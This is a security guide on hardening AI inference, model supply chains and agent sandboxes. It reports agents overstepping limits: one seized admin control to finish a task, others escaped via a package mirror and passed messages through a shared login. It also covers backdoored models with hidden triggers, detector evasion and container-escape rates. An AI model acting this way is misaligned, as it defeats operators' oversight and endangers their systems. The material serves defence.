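In August 2025, the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, that began much as the vLLM attack did. An error message revealed the private name of a block of memory that Triton's processes shared. Another weakness let an outsider use that name to read and change the memory, and then take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

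Flaws in the Container Toolkit matter once an attacker has code running in a container. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host to connect a container to the GPU. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed that a malicious container image could influence the toolkit during this step and gain full control of the host. On a shared machine, that would expose every other customer's data and models. The danger is greatest for cloud companies that let customers supply their own images. A company that runs only images it built is at much less risk, though it should still install the fix.

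| Software and flaw | Weakness | CVSS | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Web page can reach a private dashboard | 9.4 | Before 2.52.0 | 2.52.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Media parsing and a revealing error message | 9.8 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Missing size check between machines | 9.8 | Builds b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |
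| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 | Shared memory open to outsiders | 8.1 | Before 25.07 | 25.07 |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Container can take over the host | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |

CVSS scores help rank vulnerabilities, but they don't account for how an operator uses the software. The llama.cpp flaw scores 9.8 but cannot affect an operator who never turned on the optional component. The Triton flaw, which scores 8.1, may be far more urgent for a company with public-facing Triton servers.

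### A baseline, in order

The first three measures below keep outsiders away from the software, the next four limit what an intruder can do, and the last two protect the service over time.

1. **Put everything except the gateway on a private network.** Dashboards, worker ports, metrics and cache services should accept connections only from the machines that need them. The operator should check this by scanning from outside, because a single setting can expose a port. This measure alone would have stopped the ShadowRay attacks on internet-facing servers.

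2. **Require authentication on every port.** Internal ports need it too, because of browser attacks and intruders who are already on the network. Each program should have its own identity if the software allows it, so that one leaked secret doesn't open everything.

3. **Encrypt traffic between workers, and have both ends prove their identity.** Otherwise anyone who can listen to the network can collect tokens, prompts and answers. Encryption is an addition to the private network, and Ray's security guide warns against using it as a replacement.

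4. **Run processes without administrator rights.** The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported that AI agents had exploited an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and gained full administrator control. A server process with few rights gives an intruder much less to start from. It also shouldn't be able to install software or control other containers.

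5. **Make model storage read-only.** An inference server has to read weights but never needs to change them. With read-only storage, an intruder can still alter the copy in memory, but a restart restores the original.

6. **Keep cloud credentials out of the worker.** The ShadowRay attackers searched compromised machines for them. A separate process can fetch the weights before the worker starts, and the operator should block the worker from the cloud provider's internal service that hands out credentials.

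7. **Block outbound traffic by default.** ShadowRay's programs collected new instructions from a code-sharing site every 15 minutes and sent their earnings through ordinary encrypted web connections. Blocking unusual ports would not have stopped them, so the operator has to list the permitted destinations. If users can submit links to images, a separate service should download the files.

8. **Limit requests and spending.** A single user should not be able to exhaust the server's memory or the company's budget.

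9. **Pin versions, and update them deliberately.** The operator should install a specific, tested version of each component, because an automatic update can bring in unreviewed code. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* alone contained 584 changes from 270 contributors.

Old pinned versions are also a risk. A team that installed vLLM 0.14.1 in February 2026 to fix the media flaw, then stopped updating, would have missed a later fix for malicious models, described in NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), and another for memory exhaustion. Version 0.28.0, available in August, includes both. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, advises operators to look for old copies in easily forgotten places, such as base images, automated build machines and long-lived notebooks.

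The measures on this list could have prevented only part of the NEAR AI breach. Users have to be able to reach an inference server, so the first three measures may not have kept the attacker out if the malicious input came through an ordinary request. The company hasn't explained how the attacker got from that server to the chat product and the agents. Restricting the server's network connections and credentials should have made that step much harder, and deleting the discontinued product's data would have left less to take.

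### Limits at the gateway

A gateway that only counts requests gives little protection, because requests to a model vary greatly in size. A customer limited to 60 requests a minute could send 12,000 tokens a minute in 200-token questions. If each request contained a 100,000-token document, the total would be 6 million tokens, 500 times as many. The gateway should therefore also limit input tokens, output tokens, simultaneous requests and daily spending.

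Inference servers need to limit the size of media after decoding. An image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 1.2 GB of memory even if the compressed file is small. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x that let attackers without a login exhaust vLLM's memory through one family of image-reading models. OffSeq lists a similar problem, rated 7.5, in versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 of another inference server, LMDeploy. The LMDeploy flaw was in an internal service, so a gateway would help only if attackers could not bypass it. The server should have its own memory limit and restart automatically if it fails.

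Agents need a usage limit for each task. One instruction can lead an agent to call the model hundreds of times, and a mistake or a hostile web page can keep it going indefinitely. A spending limit also reduces the damage from a stolen API key.

Ordinary permission checks work less well at an AI gateway than at a conventional one. A conventional service can check whether a customer may open a particular invoice, but a prompt is free text, and the model may use a tool to look up an invoice only later. For this reason, Guo and Tomlinson consider the traditional checks often inadequate. The tool should check the user's permission at the time of the lookup, even if the gateway has already approved the request.

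The gateway also becomes a target, since it holds keys for many models and handles everyone's requests. In October 2026, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported flaws in LiteLLM that could affect millions of users. *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported five flaws rated 9.2 in NGINX, a general-purpose web server that many operators put in front of their AI software. Researchers showed that one of them, about ten years old, let attackers run code without logging in. A gateway therefore needs the same security baseline as the servers behind it, and it shouldn't store anything it doesn't need.

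### One server, a shared cluster and a training cluster

A small organisation with one server can do most of this in a day. The inference server should accept only local connections, with a proxy on the same machine handling logins and encryption. Traffic between workers never leaves the machine, so encrypting it adds little unless people who don't trust one another have accounts there. The server rarely needs internet access once the model is in place. The operator should also switch off unused features, such as video input or splitting a model across machines. The greatest risk is probably that the software goes without updates because nobody is responsible for them.

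On a shared Kubernetes cluster, the operator also has to separate the users. By default, Kubernetes lets every container connect to every other, so network rules have to block traffic between teams. Ray doesn't isolate jobs from one another or control what each developer can do, and its security guide recommends a separate Ray cluster for each workload that needs isolation. Kubernetes can create a random token for each of these clusters. It can also check each user's permissions, which is better than sharing a token because an administrator can remove one person's access without affecting everyone else.

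Some commercial platforms, such as Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, apply such rules by default, setting up network isolation, authentication and user access for Ray clusters. These measures don't remove the risk from the shared kernel or the Container Toolkit. If customers can bring their own images, each customer should have separate machines or at least separate virtual machines.

A training cluster has fewer users but far more internal traffic, which operators often leave unencrypted because any delay holds up the whole run. Asad and Grunseid measured the loss of bandwidth on encrypted links for a single server, and there is no comparable published figure for thousands of servers.

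A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the small part of the traffic that controls the cluster, such as job submissions, login tokens and logs, and leave the bulk traffic unencrypted on a dedicated network inside one building. But an intruder on any machine in that network may be able to read or alter the training run, so every machine on it needs protection as strong as the most sensitive job requires. Outside code, experimental agents and ordinary office tools should run elsewhere. Links that leave the building always need encryption.

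### Leakage between users through shared caches

One user may be able to learn something about another's prompts even without breaking into the server. When a model reads a prompt, the server calculates numbers for each token and keeps them in a *key-value cache*. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those numbers and start answering sooner. A user who guesses how a prompt begins, sends that text, and gets an unusually fast response can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

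Gu, Li and colleagues tested commercial services in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) and found prompt caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. An attacker has to guess the cached text, so a long, unpredictable document is fairly safe. A standard form with one unknown field, such as a diagnosis, is easier to attack because there may be only a few hundred possibilities.

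Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this but uses more computing time and memory. Suppose 1,000 customers each send ten requests, and every request begins with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions from the operator, followed by a different 200-token question. If the model has 80 layers and stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 0.66 GB for one copy of the instructions.

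| Cache | Prompt tokens to process | Memory to keep all copies of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 2.0 million | 0.66 GB |
| Separate for each customer | 4.0 million | 655 GB |
| Turned off | 22 million | None |

In this example, separate caches double the computation needed to read prompts, and turning the cache off multiplies it by 11. Total computation rises by a smaller factor, because generating the answers takes the same amount in all three cases. Memory may be the bigger problem, because few servers can hold 655 GB of cache. Most would have to discard some copies and recalculate them.

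The operator can avoid most of this extra work by sharing the cache only for its own standard instructions and keeping each customer's text in a separate cache. Sharing the instructions reveals nothing about any customer, and in the example it requires no more work than a fully shared cache. Some inference servers don't support this division. On those, an operator whose customers don't trust one another should use separate caches despite the extra work, whereas a single research team can usually share one.

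Some systems, such as LMCache and Mooncake, also store caches outside the accelerators so that many servers can use them. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026) lists a critical memory flaw in Mooncake. An attacker who breaks into such a store finds data derived from many users' prompts in one place and doesn't need to guess anything from response times. Operators should protect the store as carefully as the prompts themselves and delete entries after a short time.

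## Checking models, packages and data before they are let in

Firewalls and logins keep attackers from connecting to a cluster, but they don't stop the operator's own staff from downloading malicious files. Guo and Tomlinson observe that developers turn to third-party models and datasets because data is scarce and training is expensive, and that incidents involving malicious models on sharing sites have increased significantly. An operator therefore needs an admission procedure, a fixed series of checks that every outside file must pass before it reaches an important machine.

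### An admission procedure for a downloaded model

1. Identify who made this particular file. The uploader is often not the original developer.
2. Pin the exact version by its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. A name or a "latest" label can point to a different file tomorrow, but any change to a file changes its hash.
3. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one.
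4. Refuse formats that can run code, or convert them on a disposable machine.
5. Scan the whole download, including code, settings and templates as well as weights.
6. Load the model in a sandbox with no network access and no credentials, and log the files it opens and the connections it attempts.
7. Test its behaviour.
8. Record the hash, the source, the test results, the permitted uses and the name of the person who approved it.

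Production servers should load only models whose hashes are in that record. This also prevents a team from deploying the wrong model by accident. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval before any model goes into production.

Some of the most useful checks are simple, such as comparing the size of a model's weights file with the size it should be. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a malicious model on Hugging Face that was downloaded 108 times in three days without any of the site's scanners detecting it. It posed as a language model whose weights should have been about 300 MB, but its weights file was 10 KB.

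### Formats that can run code

Pickle, the Python format that made several inference servers vulnerable to messages from other machines, is also the most popular format for sharing models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most instructions create ordinary numbers and lists, but others import a Python function and call it with inputs from the file (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, *ShadowPickle*, 2026). PyTorch uses these function calls to rebuild its own data types. An attacker can use them to run system commands with the permissions of the program that opened the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt.

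The *safetensors* format avoids this problem by leaving instructions out. The file starts with a table that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The format cannot express a function call, so loading the weights cannot run code from the file. A bug in the loading software could still make loading unsafe, but a patch can fix that, whereas pickle's ability to call functions is part of its design.

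Operators should ask for safetensors files wherever a publisher offers them. Converting a pickle file means opening it, which runs its instructions, so operators have to do this on a machine with no network connection or credentials and should wipe it afterwards. PyTorch's default restricted loading mode is a useful extra barrier but doesn't replace these precautions, since Pradhan and colleagues got malicious files past it, and past scanners 63% of the time.

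Some models need custom Python code that comes in the same download as the weights. Even if the weights file is safe, that code can do anything an ordinary program can. The operator should refuse to run it by default, or have someone review it and then pin the reviewed copy.

*Chat templates* are easier to overlook. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training, and it runs on every request before the text reaches the model. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates of 18 models, so that the template added hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and the researchers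 measured no change when it was absent. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

Reviewing templates is manageable because many models share them. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. An operator can compare each incoming template with the original developer's version, approve it once, and have a person review only those that differ.

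### What scanners catch

Most model scanners check a file against a list of dangerous functions without running it. Ali and Case compared four such scanners with ModelShield, their own tool, which runs each model and records what it does to the operating system.

| Scanner | Found, of 41 malicious models on Hugging Face | Found, of 84 malicious test files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
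| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelShield | 41 (see below) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

ModelShield itself found the 41 models, in a scan of 105,000 uploads over six weeks in spring 2026, so its perfect score in that column is meaningless. The static scanners' scores in that column are representative only if the models ModelShield found are. Fickling does badly on the test files because it cannot read PyTorch's archive format.

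ModelShield missed 37 test files, but 23 of them did only harmless things when run, such as printing a message. Most of the others were faulty or needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. A more worrying weakness is that malicious code can stay inactive during the scan and wait for a certain date or input.

In another test, closer to everyday use, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, but only 8 of those were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for each real detection. A sharing site could hardly investigate them all by hand. But fewer than 6% of the harmless models were flagged, so a company that admits 200 models a year would get about 11 false alarms, and could inspect each flagged model or choose a different one.

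ModelShield found 5 of the 8. Two of the three it missed crashed the loading software before their malicious code ran. ModelAudit hung on all three of the files it missed among the 41 models. An operator who rejects any file that a scanner cannot finish would have stopped all five, so this is one of the easiest improvements to make. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner, and ModelShield's median time of 12 seconds per model is fast enough for a company.

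### What a signature proves

Scanning looks for known signs of danger, while signing establishes where a file came from. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for signing models in June 2025. The publisher lists every file in the release with its hash, then signs the list with a private key (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). Anyone with the matching public key can check that the publisher signed the list and that no file on it has changed since.

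Long-lived private keys are worth stealing, so Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF standard, avoids them. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or training system proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee has signed a model in its name. Whoever checks the signature has to specify which identity they expect, because an attacker can get a valid signature under another name.

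A signature does not show that a model is safe. A publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and a malicious publisher can sign a backdoored one. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing leaves some questions about a model open, and proposed adding SLSA, a standard record of how a piece of software was built. But that record would only help an investigator find where a problem began.

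The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing only the weights left attackers free to change templates and other surrounding code. Signing the entire release, and checking it when the model runs, blocked the attack.

Another gap is that converting or compressing a model changes the file, which invalidates the original signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap" for compressed models. It matters because volunteers, rather than the original developers, make many of the compressed copies people use. The safest course is to download the signed original, verify it, compress it in-house, and sign the result with the company's own key.

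Publishers have adopted model signing faster than users have adopted signature checks. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task. A Kubernetes add-on can check them automatically before a container starts, so that protection doesn't depend on people remembering to do it.

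### The LiteLLM compromise

Software packages need the same checks as models, because a package runs with the permissions of the program that imports it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own.

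The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build system, and that the attacker used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub never changed. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) reports that they were removed three hours after the upload.

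Pinning packages to exact versions stopped the attack. People who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could receive a malicious one, but LiteLLM's official container image pinned every package and was unaffected. Some people were exposed because another tool installed LiteLLM for them. A pinned list therefore has to include indirect dependencies, and it should include hashes in case someone replaces the file behind an old version number.

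Pinning package versions doesn't protect a team that updates while a compromised release is available. A package mirror can reduce that risk by holding back new releases for a week, which would have been long enough in this case. Urgent security fixes can go through faster once someone has reviewed them. The mirror needs hardening too, because it connects a closed network to the internet and can become an escape route. Blocking outbound traffic by default would have kept the stolen credentials from leaving the network.

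A signature might not have helped, because an attacker who can publish in a project's name may also be able to sign in its name. Comparing the package with the public source code would have shown that the two differed. The maintainers later checked earlier releases this way and began signing their container images. They also told anyone who had run a malicious version to replace every credential on the machine.

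Trivy's suspected role is a reason to secure the admission procedure itself. Scanners read untrusted files and often run next to valuable credentials. They should run on separate machines, at pinned versions, with no ability to publish or deploy anything.

### What behaviour tests find, and what they miss

A model can pass every check on its files and still have learned something harmful. Behaviour tests can find problems that appear in ordinary use. An operator can put the same questions to the downloaded model and the model it supposedly derives from, then look for lost abilities, missing refusals or unexpected tool calls. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning made some models unusually easy to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) or changed their scores on truthfulness tests. Either result is a good reason to reject a model.

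Hidden triggers are much harder to find. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that leaks credentials through a hidden tool call, but only when the system date is in 2026. Its visible answer is the same whether or not it leaks them, so testers who read only the answers would miss the backdoor. They would also miss it if every test used a date in 2025.

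Guessing at random is an impractical way to find a backdoor's trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token phrases. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years, and trying every four-token phrase would take about 200,000 years. In practice the search is somewhat easier, because a backdoor often responds to part of its trigger or to a misspelt version.

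Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses this. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training text, which often include the poisoned examples, then looks for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%), with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner works best on this kind of backdoor and less well when the output varies, for example when the trigger makes a model write insecure code.

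Suppose one in 1,000 models has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. The scanner misses 12% of these backdoors, so about one in 8,000 of the models that pass still has one. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the calculation doesn't apply if an attacker knows how the scanner works and trains the backdoor to avoid it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much difference such an attacker can make. Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method compares its weights with those of the original model and several clean variants, and looks for a token to which fine-tuning made the model unusually sensitive. On two small models, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained backdoors to evade the method, it missed all 16 made with one technique and both made with another. Four of the 16 made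 with the first technique stopped working, but both made with the second remained fully effective.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success against one attempt at evasion. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. In all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance. The ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order about 0.02. The method points to a suspicious topic rather than the exact trigger, and it needs test prompts close to that topic. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, so an auditor whose prompts are further from the topic might do worse.

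In the largest and most discouraging of these tests, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has no clean model for comparison. Methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke the behaviour never recovered the trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. Testing candidate phrases one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates, so this shows that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is much easier than finding one.

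Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of some kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no practical test will detect. Attackers more commonly create backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data, and the proofs don't necessarily apply to those, so better detectors are still worth developing.

### Limiting what an untrusted model can reach

Since a clean result cannot rule out a backdoor, operators should limit what an untrusted model can reach. The agent in *SilentCall* could not have leaked anything from a machine with no credentials and no outbound connection, even if nobody had discovered its trigger. A model from an unknown uploader might be acceptable for summarising public documents in a sandbox, but it should not read customers' email, hold cloud keys or deploy software. A high score on a capability test is a reason to tighten these limits.

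These limits don't protect people who act on what the model writes. A backdoored coding assistant can insert a security flaw without any network access, and the flaw takes effect once an employee installs the code. Operators should therefore review code the model writes as they would a stranger's contribution.

Monitoring a model during use can add some protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's internal activity to predict whether it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. Researchers built the models for these experiments, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a backdoor made by a careful attacker.

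### Training data

A developer that trains or fine-tunes its own models has to check the data it brings in as carefully as the models. Datasets can include loading scripts, which are ordinary programs and need the same review as custom model code. The text itself is harder to check. *SilentCall* found that planting a backdoor depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, so a small poisoned batch may still do harm when mixed into a much larger dataset.

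Good records let a developer respond when a source turns out to be bad. Guo and Tomlinson recommend chain-of-custody records that track data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights, with automatic logging wherever someone reads or changes it. They argue that occasional audits are not enough because data and models change constantly. For each dataset, a developer should at least record the source, date, hash, processing steps and the checkpoints trained on it. People who can edit the data should not have access to the logs.

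Tools for verifying training data are less mature than those for signing models. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore's model signatures do not cover the origin of training data, and that the usual formats for listing a model's components provide no cryptographic proof that the list is accurate. The OpenSSF standard lets developers include their own datasets in the list of signed files, but the signature only shows that the datasets have not changed since signing.

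After each retraining, the developer should repeat the behaviour tests and compare the results with the previous checkpoint's. If a new source looks suspicious, training a second small model without it can show whether the source caused the change. Deleting bad data does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Safety training may not repair it either, as Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds failed to remove a backdoor. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the bad data arrived is more reliable, but the developer must have kept such a checkpoint and know when the data entered.

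## Isolating the code that models write and run

Admission checks cover files that exist before a job starts. An agent with a shell (a command line from which it can run any program) writes new code as it works, so nobody can review that code in advance. The operator has to limit what the code can damage and which systems it can reach.

### Why an agent needs containment without an attacker

Prompt injection is one reason to contain an agent, but an agent can also do harm with no outsider involved. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to edit a post on a practice social media site to show a particular time. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The training system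 rewarded it for finishing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

When its route to its goal was blocked, this agent was skilled enough to find another, though nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one training run and was especially common when the agent lacked tools or internet access it expected.

Agents also break things by accident. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the system that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents. The system has several units, and a single one handles about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. Huang and colleagues warn that agents may corrupt files, use up a machine's resources or disrupt other jobs.

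Authorizing an agent to attack one target doesn't stop it from reaching others. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises operators to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it.

### Five ways to separate code from the host

A program makes requests, known as *system calls*, to a kernel to open files, send data and start other programs. Sandboxes on a shared machine differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to METR's evaluation platform Hawk, compares sandboxes on this basis.

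An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw or careless setting may expose the host and every other container on it. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted such weaknesses and found that Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 56% of attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview completed every escape task at least once. A patched, carefully configured container should be harder to escape, but the paper cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine is the bare minimum, with a container inside it as an extra layer.

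Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts most system calls and handles them in its own code (*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, 2026). An attack written for the host's kernel hits gVisor instead, so an intruder would usually need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the host. However, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that "secure containers", the category that includes gVisor, were the slowest platforms it tested and no better than ordinary containers on one measure of security. The software has changed since then, but the result is a reason not to treat gVisor as equal to a virtual machine.

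A microVM has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the *hypervisor*, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, or in the virtual devices the hypervisor provides. *Aquifer* (2026) describes this boundary as much smaller and more stable than the one around a container. Marchand and colleagues did not test hypervisor escapes, so their results include no comparable escape rate for microVMs.

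Separate physical machines don't share a hypervisor, so an agent on one has to attack something it can reach over the network or leave malicious firmware for the machine's next user. Air-gapping a machine also cuts it off from the outside network, but then the model has to run behind the air gap, which brings its weights closer to the agent. The inference servers and the sandboxes should still be separate machines, joined by a narrow connection that carries only the model's input and output.

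In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) measured startup times for Docker (the most common container software), gVisor, and two microVM systems, Kata and Firecracker. Moore and Zenla work for a company that sells a competing product. The times in the last two rows below are rough estimates.

| Isolation | What an escape requires | Startup | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A flaw in the shared kernel or container software, or a careless setting | 0.57 seconds | Very little |
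| gVisor | A flaw in gVisor, and usually one in the host's kernel | 0.68 seconds | Slower file access, and some tools fail |
| MicroVM | A flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device | 1.9 seconds (Kata), 2.4 seconds (Firecracker) | More memory |
| Separate machine | A flaw in something it can reach over the network, or lasting changes to firmware | Minutes | A whole machine |
| Air-gapped machine | A person or drive that carries data across, or a hidden wireless signal | Hours or days to bring in new material | Staff time, and a copy of the model inside |

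Firecracker's developers claim a much shorter startup time, with application code running within 125 milliseconds (Jain, 2020, *Study of Firecracker MicroVM*). Moore and Zenla's figure also includes starting a container inside the virtual machine.

At scale, memory matters more than startup time. Huang and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Running 100,000 sandboxes at once would take about 32 machines with containers or 125 with microVMs. DeepSeek compromises by running its containers inside larger virtual machines, so code that escapes a container can reach neighbouring containers but not the physical host. DeepSeek recommends microVMs for security-sensitive tasks.

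Firecracker and Kata can also be expensive for small operators, because they need processor features that many rented virtual machines don't offer. Moore and Zenla put the price of a suitable physical machine at over $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine. An operator who runs 100 microVMs on the physical machine pays about 4 cents an hour for each, but one who needs a single sandbox pays the full amount.

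Most of these options don't cover work on GPUs. None of the hardened sandboxes METR offers can use a GPU, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container. Because of the Rowhammer attacks on workstation cards, a skilled agent that needs a GPU should have a physical machine to itself.

### Closing the indirect paths

Even an inescapable sandbox gives little protection if the code inside can make another machine connect to the internet for it. The remaining steps deal with what surrounds the sandbox.

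**Network rules should be enforced from outside the sandbox**, because an agent that gains administrator rights can change any rule stored inside it. In METR's most restrictive microVM setting, the virtual machine has no network card, and a proxy outside it passes traffic only to approved sites. OpenAI now surrounds each high-risk sandbox with one set of network controls and the whole cluster with an independent set. It has also added measures to stop workloads from changing their own limits.

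Someone also has to check that the isolation rules work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which models reached real systems through a connection that testers believed was closed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

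**Runs should not share credentials.** Anthropic's practices keep even the key to the model's API outside the test environment. If a task needs a login, the operator should create a short-lived one for that run alone, with only the access it needs. OpenAI gave many runs the same login to its package mirror, and agents used it to leave one another messages.

**Runs should not share a service they can write to.** One agent can pass a message to another through a file, a folder name or a cached download. Sharing read-only files is much safer, though *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* shows that sandboxes started from the same image can leak information through the time it takes to read a file. DeepSeek's microVMs share cached copies of image files to save memory, which may weaken isolation slightly. Runs that must not communicate should be on separate machines.

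**Each sandbox should be destroyed after one run.** *Readie* (2026) describes a system that copies a fresh container from a prepared snapshot for each script, then destroys the container after the run. DeepSeek sets a time limit on every sandbox so that abandoned ones don't accumulate, but for short scripts it reuses containers and cleans them on a "best-effort" basis. Best-effort cleaning is reasonable for checking a programming exercise, but too weak for an agent that scores well on hacking tests.

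Developers should plant decoy secrets, which are fake passwords or keys that no legitimate task needs. Any attempt to use one is suspicious. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A decoy must not give access to anything real. In a hacking test, it should also be well away from the assigned target, because the model is supposed to collect passwords there and would set off false alarms.

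**Isolating a sandbox requires a list of every service it can reach, and of what each of those can reach in turn.** OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but their package mirror did, and agents got out by exploiting flaws in the mirror. The list has to continue until every path ends at a machine with no further connections or at a barrier that someone has tested.

| The sandbox can reach | That service may reach | Safer arrangement |
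|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public package sites, and other addresses if it has a flaw | A read-only copy with no internet connection |
| Web cache | Live websites | Saved pages only |
| Model provider's API | The whole internet, through built-in search or links to files | Provider-run tools switched off, and files sent only within the request |
| Store of container images | Outside image stores, and every run that loads an image from it | Read-only images, pinned by hash |
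| Log collector | Staff computers and other runs' records | A one-way connection that agents cannot read from |

The model provider's API is an easily overlooked way around a sandbox's network rules. If a model uses its provider's web search, the search runs on the provider's servers, where those rules don't apply. An image link can also get around them, because the provider may fetch the image. METR can block both for runs at its strict level. The error message omits the setting that would allow the request, because the model under test may read the message.

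### What zero escapes can prove

Before an evaluation begins, Anthropic asks testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, the sandbox has to change, but repeated failures to escape are much harder to interpret.

Suppose an agent tries to escape 300 times and always fails. If its true escape rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but does not rule out lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

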